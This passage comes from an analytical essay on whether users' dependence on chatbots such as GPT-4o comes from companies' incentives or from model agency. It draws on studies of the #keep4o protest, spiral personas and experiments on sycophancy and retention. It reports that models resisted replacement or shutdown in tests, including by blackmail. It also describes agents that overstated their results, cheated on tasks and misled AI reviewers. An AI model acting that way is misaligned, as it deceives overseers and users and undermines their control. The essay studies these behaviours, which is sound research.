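An early reader of Lopez's article objected that the users' beliefs could explain their posts, since someone convinced that a thinking being is trapped in a chat window has an ordinary reason to publicise its case. The reader compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts, which leaves out that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that many users were also acting out of an inflated self-importance that the chatbot had encouraged. Even if Lopez is right, people still decided to post, and the model contributed by flattering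 them.

Sycophancy explains much of the rest. A chatbot is likely to agree with a user who hints that it may be conscious, and it will write a manifesto if asked. A few personas opposed spiralism, apparently mirroring their users' views. In one case in the CivAI article, a user believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged ChatGPT's claims. When the user confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that this confession may itself be sycophantic. The same doubt applies to everything the personas wrote about wanting to survive.

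The personas also wrote about an "ache" at losing everything when a chat ends. Lopez doubts that this came from science fiction. She suggests that the model may be predicting what a person in such a strange position would feel, which a model can do without having a goal.

The spiral personas are reasonable evidence of learned retention behaviour, since one model drew many people into long relationships with similar characters. The personas' advice to move to another provider may be a sign of something beyond retention, but a user who loves a character and fears losing it would want a backup anyway, and may well have asked for one.

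### The campaign to save GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, after 451 days. Protest under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again to paying users. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could pass sensitive conversations to a model other than the one the user had chosen. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT two weeks later. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) found that protest posts peaked around that date, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back.

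The first removal is useful to study because people lost one model and the freedom to choose it but kept the rest of the service, including the app and their accounts.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment, such as grief for a lost friend, and 13% described relying on GPT-4o, for example in creative work. About 6% did both. One user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People in the sample seldom mentioned switching providers. Users of spiral personas believed the personas could move between models, but for Rui's user no competitor sold a replacement.

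These are percentages of posts, not people, so the 402 posts that expressed attachment could have come from about 40 people who each posted ten times or from most of the 381 accounts.

OpenAI's handling of the change probably caused part of the anger. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were almost twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Only 31 posts used the strongest language, such as "forced", and about half of them made claims about rights. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. If so, this part of the reaction has little to do with how the model behaved.

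Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, treated GPT-4o's removal as a natural experiment, collecting 150 posts from the first 48 hours and finding attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that the amount of public grief depends on more than the model.

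The experiment lacked a comparison group because nearly everyone lost GPT-4o at once. The posts were also sorted less consistently than reported. Naito and a language model sorted them separately and disagreed on 27 of the 150, which implies a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. Naito reports 0.82, which would be high agreement.

Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, dated August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted them into categories. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories. Of these posts, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 28% the lack of an equivalent, and only 11% personalised help or a shared history.

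People still had their stored chats, so they had little reason to complain about losing them. That ranking therefore may not mean that they missed the way GPT-4o wrote more than anything ChatGPT had stored about them. The ranking may also change, since Wu has so far compared the coding with a human's on only 200 posts, and only for the reasons.

| Study | Posts | How common attachment was | Automated or AI-written posts |
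|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 | 27% of posts | Kept posts from automated accounts |
| Naito | 150 | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts | Removed posts that looked AI-written |
| Wu | 61,846 | A stated reason in 15% of the posts clear enough to classify | No filter described |

The shares aren't comparable because each study defined attachment differently, and none is an estimate of how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. The largest sample had 6,270 accounts, about one for every 128,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. Many other users may have missed GPT-4o without posting about it.

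### What the protest can show about the model

These posts show how people felt once GPT-4o was gone or under threat. They don't show what it had written to them beforehand, so we can't tell from them whether it encouraged dependence, warned against it or was simply pleasant to use. People can mourn something that did nothing to encourage their attachment, as they do when a television series is cancelled.

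CivAI reports that an OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" described many of the messages asking him to bring GPT-4o back as "clearly written by 4o". Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found a successful tactic by luck, but she later became less sure. She also worries that future models will learn from the episode that such campaigns succeed.

A simpler explanation is that people who use GPT-4o for all their writing used it for their protests too. OpenAI's presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, so it may write movingly about its end only because somebody asked it to. Roon was also not a neutral judge of GPT-4o, since he wrote in November 2025 that he hoped it would die soon. The important question is whether the user or the model first suggested writing to OpenAI, and no published conversations seem to answer it. The studies of the protest don't answer it either,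 because Lai and Naito dealt with suspicious posts in opposite ways and neither counted how many GPT-4o had written.

The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. On the published evidence, users may have protested because the model had learned to keep them coming back, or only because it did its job well. The protest provides almost no evidence of model agency.

### Whether GPT-4o was warmer than its successors

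Many protesters said the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
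|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

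Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because its inconsistency produced occasional striking insights that they remembered. Their own figures fit this poorly, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, yet no comparable campaign formed to save o4-mini. They reply that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, but ChatGPT users could also choose it until OpenAI retired both models together.

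The test doesn't prove that users imagined the change. Most scores were close to the maximum, which left little room to show differences. The first author's company makes the automated judge, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human experts. The protesters of August 2025 were also comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5, not with GPT-5-mini. The GPT-4o in the test may not be the one they missed, because Keeman and Keeman used OpenAI's API, and Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT used. GPT-5 was also less flattering than GPT-4o, and a scale for empathy might not detect the loss of flattery.

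The boundary scores are the most relevant to whether the model itself encouraged dependence. In some of the conversations, the scripted user was a lonely retiree coming to depend on the chatbot or someone seeking a romance with it. A model that cultivated dependence should have scored badly there, but Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-4o maintained boundaries as well as its successors did. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o sought attachment, to the extent that the tested version resembled the one in ChatGPT.

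### Avoiding replacement and creating dependence

Developers and outside researchers have also tested whether models act to avoid replacement, and in artificial situations some do. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model preferred acceptable means such as pleading with decision-makers, but sometimes resorted to blackmail when the test left it few options. Anthropic then reported similar behaviour in models from several other developers, though it said it had not seen this in real use. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, found in 2025 that some models interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained that result, because the behaviour disappeared once the instructions gave the shutdown priority over the task.

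These tests come closer to showing model agency than the spiral personas or the Keep4o protest do, because the models were responding to the prospect of their own replacement. But the situations were contrived, and the results depended heavily on the model and the wording. A model may also resist shutdown only because being shut down would keep it from finishing its task.

Resisting a shutdown is also very different from making people dependent. An agent that interferes with a shutdown acts against its operator, usually once, using whatever computer tools it has. Making people dependent takes many ordinary conversations over weeks or months, and the model can't remember earlier ones unless the product gives it a memory. A model could be good at one and never attempt the other. In June 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, published tests in which GPT-4o played a deployed assistant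 and often chose to keep itself running instead of letting safer software replace it. Those tests don't show that GPT-4o encouraged users to depend on it, and a coding agent that made the same choice could still be easy for its customer to replace.

The audit of companion apps and the benchmarks of retention tactics don't vary what a model is told about its own future. There seems to be no published test of whether a model encourages users to rely on it more when it is told it will be replaced, so the claim that models deliberately make AI hard to give up relies on an analogy with shutdown tests.

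### Misaligned without a plan

Some researchers think that current models misbehave often but don't scheme for influence. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues this from one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It describes models that exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheated on very hard tasks without making that clear. This behavior was worst on large tasks that were hard to check.

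The post calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to look as though it has done well, sometimes in ways that make the work worse. It attributes the behaviour to training that rewards work for looking good to human or automated graders. It describes the behaviour as a jumble of habits that earned high scores, rather than the result of coherent goals or intentional sabotage. When users asked directly, the models usually admitted that they had left work unfinished, which would be odd for a system carrying out a long-term deception.

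Redwood Research describes models that seemed desperate to stop, inventing time limits and other excuses to end a task early. A model trying to maximise its own use would have little reason to do that.

Apparent-success-seeking could still keep customers. Suppose a firm pays $2,000 a month for an agent that appears to save it $5,000 worth of work, but $3,500 of that work is faulty. The agent is worth only $1,500 a month, so the firm loses $500 a month. It will renew unless it finds the faults. A second agent that reviews the work may not find them either. According to the post, models' misleading write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers, occasionally even when the reviewers had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. The agent would then have learned behaviour that retains customers, even though its reward signal had nothing to do with loyalty.

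The post's evidence is limited because the researcher often ran agents for long periods on unusually difficult work, so ordinary users probably see fewer problems. Anthropic has also released newer models since. Its system cards described both models more favourably than the post does. The post suggests that this was partly because the company relied too much on its own tests and experience, and perhaps partly because of commercial incentives.

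Redwood Research's post argues that the behaviour could become dangerous. If training keeps rewarding the appearance of success, and later systems pursue it for longer and more capably, they could start tampering with the ways people judge them, and eventually seek power to protect that appearance. This resembles Christiano's account of how training could favour influence-seeking, but the post presents it as a future risk. It gives about a 70% chance that the present problems will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar ones to persist in work where even experts disagree about quality. Customers would also find it hardest to tell whether a rival's model was better in that kind of work.

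## How company and model incentives strengthen or hide each other

An AI agent that looks more successful than it is can lead a customer to renew their subscription for another year. The developer can't tell from its sales figures that this is why the customer renewed.

Company incentives and model behaviour can strengthen each other in this way, and they can also hide each other. The table grades the evidence for seven channels. "Observed" means somebody has recorded the channel in a product people use. "Partly supported" means the evidence covers only some of the steps or comes from experiments, and "conjectured" means the channel rests on argument.

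| Channel | Effect | Grade | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on approval or engagement teaches a model to keep users | Strengthens | Partly supported | That this training alone made real users stay |
| Companies keep and copy the versions that hold users best | Strengthens | Partly supported | That the effect builds up from model to model |
| Memory gives a persona continuity between chats | Strengthens | Partly supported | That continuity makes people stay |
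| Attached users make a model costly to retire, and the company earns money from them | Strengthens | Observed | That a company planned it |
| A company that counts rising use as success doesn't look for dependence | Hides | Partly supported | That this is why a company failed to look |
| Dependence and good design raise the same metrics | Hides | Observed for ratings | How much of a rise in return rates comes from dependence |
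| Blaming "the AI" hides a business decision | Hides | Conjectured | A case in which it shielded a company |

### How training and selection favour retention

Williams and colleagues point out that user ratings attract developers because they cost nothing to collect and because satisfied users tend to use a product more. In their experiments with simulated users, a safety-trained model learned harmful ways to please people within a few rounds of training.

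In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern among real users of Anthropic's Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude models search for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could give a person false beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

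A company that trained directly on those ratings would reward such conversations. Developers often take the reward signal instead from a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had the preference model choose among the answers. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. On this evidence, Anthropic's reward signal would neither have taught the behaviour nor removed it from a model that already had it.

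Companies rarely publish how they train for engagement, so El and Zou (2025) simulated it in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 personas simulated by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, then checked it for five kinds of harmful content, such as disinformation. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten checks, although the models were told to stay truthful.

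The exception was in the social media task, where engagement was the goal. When training also used the audience's comments, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's. The posts were single messages, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot trained for engagement would keep its users.

A company can also favour retention by repeatedly releasing whichever version brings the most people back. In the earlier example, the return rates of the candidate versions had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and five such choices raised the rate by about three points if the gains added up. Some of that rise could come from dependence. Suppose differences in usefulness have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and unrelated differences in how much the versions encourage dependence have one of 0.3. Together they produce the same half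 point:

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

Dependence accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, or 36%. The company wanted a more useful product and mostly got one, but about one point of the three-point rise comes from people depending on it more.

The closest real example is HH, the version of GPT-4o that users returned to more often, according to OpenAI employees. OpenAI withdrew it within days of release, and the later GPT-5 flattered people less. So there is evidence for one round of selection, but not for selection building up over successive models. Other companies could copy a version that keeps users coming back, by imitating its style or training on its answers, but nobody seems to have traced a habit that retains users from one company's model to another's.

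Even a tendency that had built up over many rounds of selection would count only as learned retention behaviour, because selection can favour it in a model that has no information about being selected.

### Memory, loyalty and the price of retirement

A chatbot companion without a memory feature starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues found that the most attached users worked around this by keeping "memory files" that recorded the AI's name, their anniversaries and their shared history, so that the same partner would appear in the next session.

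This shows that people use memory to preserve a persona, but it may matter less than the files suggest. The vast majority of attached users were attached to the AI system as they experienced it, and a smaller group to a character they had constructed. Sharma and colleagues examined one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether continuity brought anyone back.

Companies are building more of this continuity into their products. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant draws on more of a user's context, and that Plus and Pro subscribers got the enhanced version first. Better personalisation could strengthen users' attachment and give them a reason to subscribe. But the same model asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't only trying to prolong conversations. Import tools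 can also carry some of a user's history to a rival, so users may be able to keep the persona after they cancel.

Users' attachment clearly affected a company's decision in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and restored it within days after users protested. Free users had been able to talk to GPT-4o before, but now they needed a paid plan, which cost $20 a month for Plus. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* compares this to a dealer's free sample. The comparison fits the result better than the intention, because OpenAI had meant to take the model away from paying users too. OpenAI misjudged how strong users' loyalty was, then earned money from it.

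### What the metrics leave out

Ratings reflect the harms that users notice. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, people who sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it tended to give a thumbs-down. People who adopted a false belief that Claude encouraged gave a thumbs-up more often than average, presumably because they still believed it.

Averages also hide rare problems. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for false beliefs, the most common type of severe potential, appeared in 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Yet if all those users changed their rating from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The problem was rare in software development, which made up about 40% of use. It was concentrated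 in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for some type of problem.

Return rates have a similar weakness. Some of the most dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. The number of daily users counts a person like that the same as a programmer who uses Claude because it writes good code.

A company that treats the total as a sign of success has little reason to ask how many of each it has. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test before the GPT-4o update, which fits this, but the company may also have underestimated the problem for other reasons. Some people who judge models also have no personal experience of this kind of use. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and said he wouldn't know how to test for that.

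Anthropic's research suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always stop companies from investigating their own products. Its researchers published an unflattering trend, in which the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share increased sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

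It is unclear whether the new models caused the rise. The rise took several months, whereas a change caused only by the release should have appeared at once. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, 20 of 700 are worrying. The share rises from 2% to 2.9% even though the model treats vulnerable people the same way. A company that checks whether its models foster dependence can therefore find a suspicious trend and still not know the cause.

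### Whom users hold responsible

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot replies. Participants read 11 short scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply, and said whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive. If something did, they also said who was responsible. The answers depended heavily on the scenario.

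| What the chatbot did | Blamed the company | Blamed the model | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Gave academic references that appeared to be invented | 11 | 13 | 2 |

A company decides whether to release a model that invents references and whether to add a check for them. People may overlook those decisions and blame only the model, because an invented reference looks like a malfunction rather than something a person designed, as a false licence number does. Disclaimers had a similar effect on one participant, who thought they put the company in a "grey area".

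Participants were least likely to notice some of the tactics that most resemble attempts to retain users. Only half recognised excessive flattery as manipulative, and 56% recognised padding, such as a needlessly long answer that prolongs the conversation. By comparison, 91% recognised unrequested product recommendations. Six people blamed the user for believing the flattery.

The paper's counts do not quite agree. It reports that 17 people recognised the flattery, but also that 8 of 25 preferred the flattering reply. Some participants may have recognised the tactic only after the interviewer explained it. If so, about a third of those who knew the reply was manipulative still preferred it.

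The sample was small and young, each tactic appeared in only one scenario, and nobody had suffered harm. The study shows that some people blame a model for behaviour that a company could have prevented, but not that this blame has protected a company. Shi and colleagues ascribe no intent to the models and think that the organisations behind them should be accountable. They also point out that "the AI did it" is not a defence under the EU's AI Act or in enforcement by the US Federal Trade Commission.

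### Whether the problem lies upstream

Some critics would go further and blame the company almost entirely. The company chooses the reward signal, decides which metrics matter and releases the version that does best on them, so a model that flatters people or encourages dependence is doing what the company trained it to do. On this view, talk of AI misbehaviour draws attention away from the company's business decisions.

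The argument is convincing about responsibility, because a company can find out what its ratings reward before it trains on them, as Anthropic's study shows. The argument also fits the known remedies, since OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery by changing the model and its instructions.

Company incentives are less convincing as a complete explanation for lock-in. In El and Zou's experiment, the same target made one model's posts less truthful and the other's more truthful, so the target alone couldn't predict the effect. Users also create some of the demand. In conversations with potential for false beliefs, Sharma and colleagues most often found people actively seeking confirmation and building on it. A company is responsible for deciding to train on ratings, but it did not create users' wish to hear that they are right.

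The upstream argument is also compatible with model agency. Training could produce a model that acts to stay in use, and the company would still have made the choices that led to it. A person could hold the company fully responsible and still be seriously worried about the model.

### What a company's motive leaves open

It follows that a sufficient corporate explanation does not show that model agency is absent. A calculation with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot acts to keep itself in use. Its developer profits from retention and has trained it on user ratings, so even without agency there is a 90% chance that it encourages people to stay. With agency the chance is 95%. If the investigator finds that it does encourage people to stay, the probability of agency becomes

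(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

The finding barely changes the probability that the chatbot has agency. If the developer had no motive to produce this behavior, and only 10% of chatbots without agency showed it, the same finding would raise that probability to about 33%.

The commercial motive therefore hides model agency, because clingy replies, the most visible evidence that models are trying to stay in use, are almost worthless as evidence when the company profits from them. But the company's profits don't justify pushing the estimate below 5% either.

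The sceptic still has good reason to start with a low probability that a model is cultivating users to avoid being replaced. Experiments have shown that training on approval produces manipulative habits, but no published test has found a model cultivating users for that purpose. This argument is about how often each behaviour occurs, and it would be just as strong if the company earned nothing from retention.

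### Dependence that nobody intends

A third position is that dependence could become dangerous even if no company or model sought it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people for long. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and the share that goes to pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

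If AI does most of the work, the economy needs people less. People who no longer earn wages also have less money to influence what companies produce. Where the economy already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. People's loss of influence in one area can then cause losses in another, as when companies that gain economic power from AI use that power to influence laws.

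Competition drives the process in the economy. Suppose two firms each make a product for $92 and sell it for $100. One of them dismisses the people who check its AI system's work, which cuts the cost to $86, and lowers its price to $95. It earns $9 on each sale instead of $8. The other firm can match the price and earn $3, lose customers, or dismiss its own checkers. If it dismisses them, both firms depend on AI more than before, although neither firm intended this and the models only did the work they were given.

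Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill even before AI can take it over, because they expect that it will. This makes the change harder to reverse, since the people who could have done the work never learn how.

In the milder version of their scenario, people become richer through investments or government payments while they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. Growth would look healthy and mask this loss of influence across the whole economy, much as a rising count of daily users looks healthy to the company that owns the chatbot.

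The argument explains dependence on AI better than it explains loyalty to any one product. A firm under pressure to cut costs has good reason to switch to a cheaper model, so the same competition that makes it rely on AI should weaken vendor lock-in. The larger forecast holds only if AI becomes better or cheaper than people at almost everything. Labour's share of the economy stayed stable through earlier waves of automation, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in general. Past data can't settle whether AI will be different in this way.

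Even if nobody intended the outcome, people made decisions that led to it. In the example, a manager dismissed the checkers, and a rule that made every firm keep them would remove the advantage of dismissing them first. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would hold, because the companies that gain from AI would use their influence to oppose them. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. If they are right, people could lose the ability to do without a company's models even if the company removed every retention tactic from them.

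### When the two incentives conflict

A developer wants customers to keep using its product as new models replace old ones, whereas a model that acted to stay in use would favour itself over its successor. Outside observers can't tell these two aims apart until the developer offers a newer model.

OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o permanently in February 2026 shows the developer's side of such a conflict. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimates this at about 100,000 people, but the true number may be several times higher because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If 100,000 people paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 million a year, and OpenAI would lose only the revenue from those who cancelled. Keeping GPT-4o would have meant running and maintaining a separate model that OpenAI's critics already considered too agreeable.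 OpenAI had charged loyal users for access the previous August, but by February their subscriptions no longer justified keeping the model.

A company can also make a model's retirement easier to accept. Axios reports that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it. It made these promises partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests.

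Spiral personas that guided users to other providers may be another case where company and model incentives conflict. The commercial motive can't explain that behaviour, so it would count as stronger evidence under the calculation above, provided that the model, not the user, first suggested the move.

Training could also hide the conflict. A developer has a strong reason to train away open resistance to replacement and a weaker one to train away the charm that keeps subscribers. If a model did act to stay in use, such training could stop it from resisting openly but leave it able to keep users through charm. This is conjecture, but such a model would show no resistance to shutdown in tests while its users found it increasingly hard to give up.

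## Ways to tell the explanations apart

Researchers need experiments that change one possible cause and hold the others constant to learn whether a model keeps its users through charm or usefulness, because sales figures can't separate the two.

### Why rising use is not enough

Suppose the share of new users who are still using an assistant after a month rises from 40% to 75% over a year. During that year the company added memory, put the assistant into its office suite, and released a new model that gives better answers but also flatters people more. At least four causes could explain the increase, and because every user received all the changes at once, the figure doesn't show which one did. Measuring more users would make the figure more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. Comparing two companies has a similar problem, because their products differ in both features and models and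 attract different people.

Surveys provide limited evidence about lock-in to a single vendor. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an average of 2.83 assistants, and only 17.6% used just one, which suggests that switching is easy. But people may try three assistants and rely on one. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) therefore counts the tasks that people send to more than one assistant, and examines whether those who stay with a single product do so because of its quality or because of lock-in. Neither measure covers dependence on AI in general.

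### When two causes reinforce each other

Suppose the company assigns new users at random to four versions of its product. Two versions have sticky features, such as a memory that users can't export, and two run a model that fosters dependence, for instance by flattering people. The table shows invented figures for the share of users retained after a month.

| | Ordinary model | Dependence-fostering model |
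|---|---|---|
| No sticky features | 40% | 45% |
| Sticky features | 55% | 75% |

If an investigator removes the features from the last version, retention falls from 75% to 45%. That is 30 of the 35 points gained over the plain product, or 86%, so product design seems to explain nearly all of the gain. If a second investigator removes the model's behaviour instead, retention falls from 75% to 55%, a drop of 20 points, or 57% of the gain. Both measurements are correct, but the two drops add up to 50 points when the total gain was only 35.

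Features alone add 15 points and the model's behaviour alone adds 5. The remaining 15 appear only when both are present, perhaps because a flattering model is more persuasive when it remembers what the user is proud of. Removing either the features or the behaviour removes these shared 15 points, so both investigators count them and their totals overlap.

No single division of the 35 points into shares is therefore correct. Splitting the joint 15 points equally gives 22.5 points to the features and 12.5 to the model, but nothing in the data favours an equal split. More specific questions can still be answered. For example, a regulator who can remove only one cause should remove the features, because that lowers retention by 30 points, compared with 20 for removing the model.

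In this example, features and the model's behaviour reinforce each other even when retention is measured in odds instead of percentage points. Retention of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. Features alone multiply those odds by 1.83, and the model's behaviour alone multiplies them by 1.23. If the two acted independently on the odds, together they would raise retention to 60%, which is less than the invented figure of 75%.

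Detecting such a combination takes many more people than detecting a single cause. With 100 users in each group, the 30-point fall is about 4.5 times its standard error, which is convincing. The joint 15-point effect, which depends on all four groups, is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 500 users in each group, it would be about 3.5 times its standard error. A small trial could therefore show that both causes matter but miss that they strengthen each other.

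The example doesn't show whether the company trained the model to behave this way. Retention is also only a rough measure of dependence, so a good trial would test how people manage without the product.

### Six tests and their predictions

Few researchers can run all four versions of a commercial product, but several simpler tests each cover part of the table.

| Test | If company choices are the cause | If the model's behaviour is the cause |
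|---|---|---|
| Put one model into several products | Dependence differs between products | Dependence stays about the same |
| Put several models into one product | Dependence stays about the same | Dependence differs between models |
| Switch memory off for randomly chosen users | More of them leave | Little changes |
| Train a model with and without a reward for user ratings | The version without it tries less to keep users | Both versions try equally hard |
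| Run an open-weight model in a plain interface, with no subscription or bundle | Dependence mostly disappears | Dependence persists |
| Set the developer's interest against the model's | The model's advice suits the developer | The model's advice favours its own continued use |

Each test also needs a separate measure of how well the assistant does its job, because people may simply stay with the most useful version.

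*Selling in the Wild* (2026) showed that the second test is practical in online shops. From May to September 2026, it randomly divided visitors to 100 websites into groups. Two groups got shopping assistants that differed only in the underlying model, with the same chat window, greeting, catalogue search, tools, prompt template and price filter. Another group had no assistant. The study measured sales, but a chatbot company could use the same design to measure which users come back.

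The first test also needs a control, because two apps that license the same model usually give it different instructions, which change how it behaves. Researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and vary only things like price, notifications and memory. Otherwise, a difference in how hard the apps are to give up might still come from what the model wrote.

An experiment that switches off an assistant's memory can mislead because it makes the assistant less useful as well as easier to leave. A third group could keep their memory and also be able to move it to a competitor in one step. If people in that group leave as often as those with no memory, the prospect of losing it was keeping them from leaving, whereas if they stay, they probably value having it.

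In the fourth test, a developer would train two copies of the same model, one with user ratings and one without. A clear difference in how much the copies discouraged users from leaving would point to the company, which chooses the reward signal. If both did so equally, the behavior would have come from elsewhere, such as human dialogue in the training data. Ratings also carry information about which answers help people, so the copy trained without them might be less helpful too.

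Testing an open-weight model in a plain interface removes the influence of the commercial product, but the developer may have trained the model on user approval. If people still became dependent on it, bundles and subscriptions would not be necessary for dependence, but the developer's training could still be responsible. People who install such models are also unusual, so a fair test would randomly assign ordinary users to use one.

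Only the last test addresses model agency directly. Suppose a developer wants subscribers to move from an old model to a newer one that costs less to run. Researchers could simulate users who ask the old model whether they should switch, and vary its instructions. Some versions would include the developer's wish that users switch, and others would also mention that the old model will be retired once enough of them have left.

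A learned habit of keeping users should be about equally strong in every version of the test. A model acting for its own continued use would discourage people more when its retirement depended on their answer. A model serving its developer would recommend the move when the developer wanted it. With 200 conversations for each version, an increase in discouraging replies from 10% to 25% would be about four times its standard error. Some versions should announce the retirement of an unrelated model, in case any mention of retirement prompts a dramatic reply learned from fiction. Even then, a model might recognise the test and answer more carefully than it would with customers.

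### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers have already run trials that randomly vary a chatbot's design and measure attachment or dependence. The best known is the trial by MIT and OpenAI that linked heavier use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the trial's 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

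The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Everyone used GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether another company's model would have had a different effect. The chatbot also had different instructions for each voice, which changed what it said as well as how it sounded.

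After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who typed, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. But people who used the engaging voice also spent more time with the chatbot, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text, and people who spent more time scored higher on dependence. If the engaging voice caused the extra use and the extra use caused dependence, the adjustment would hide part of the voice's effect.

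The link between time and dependence is only a correlation, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the trial, participants received $100 for completing the study. Their daily use is therefore not evidence of attachment.

### Trials that changed the model's behaviour

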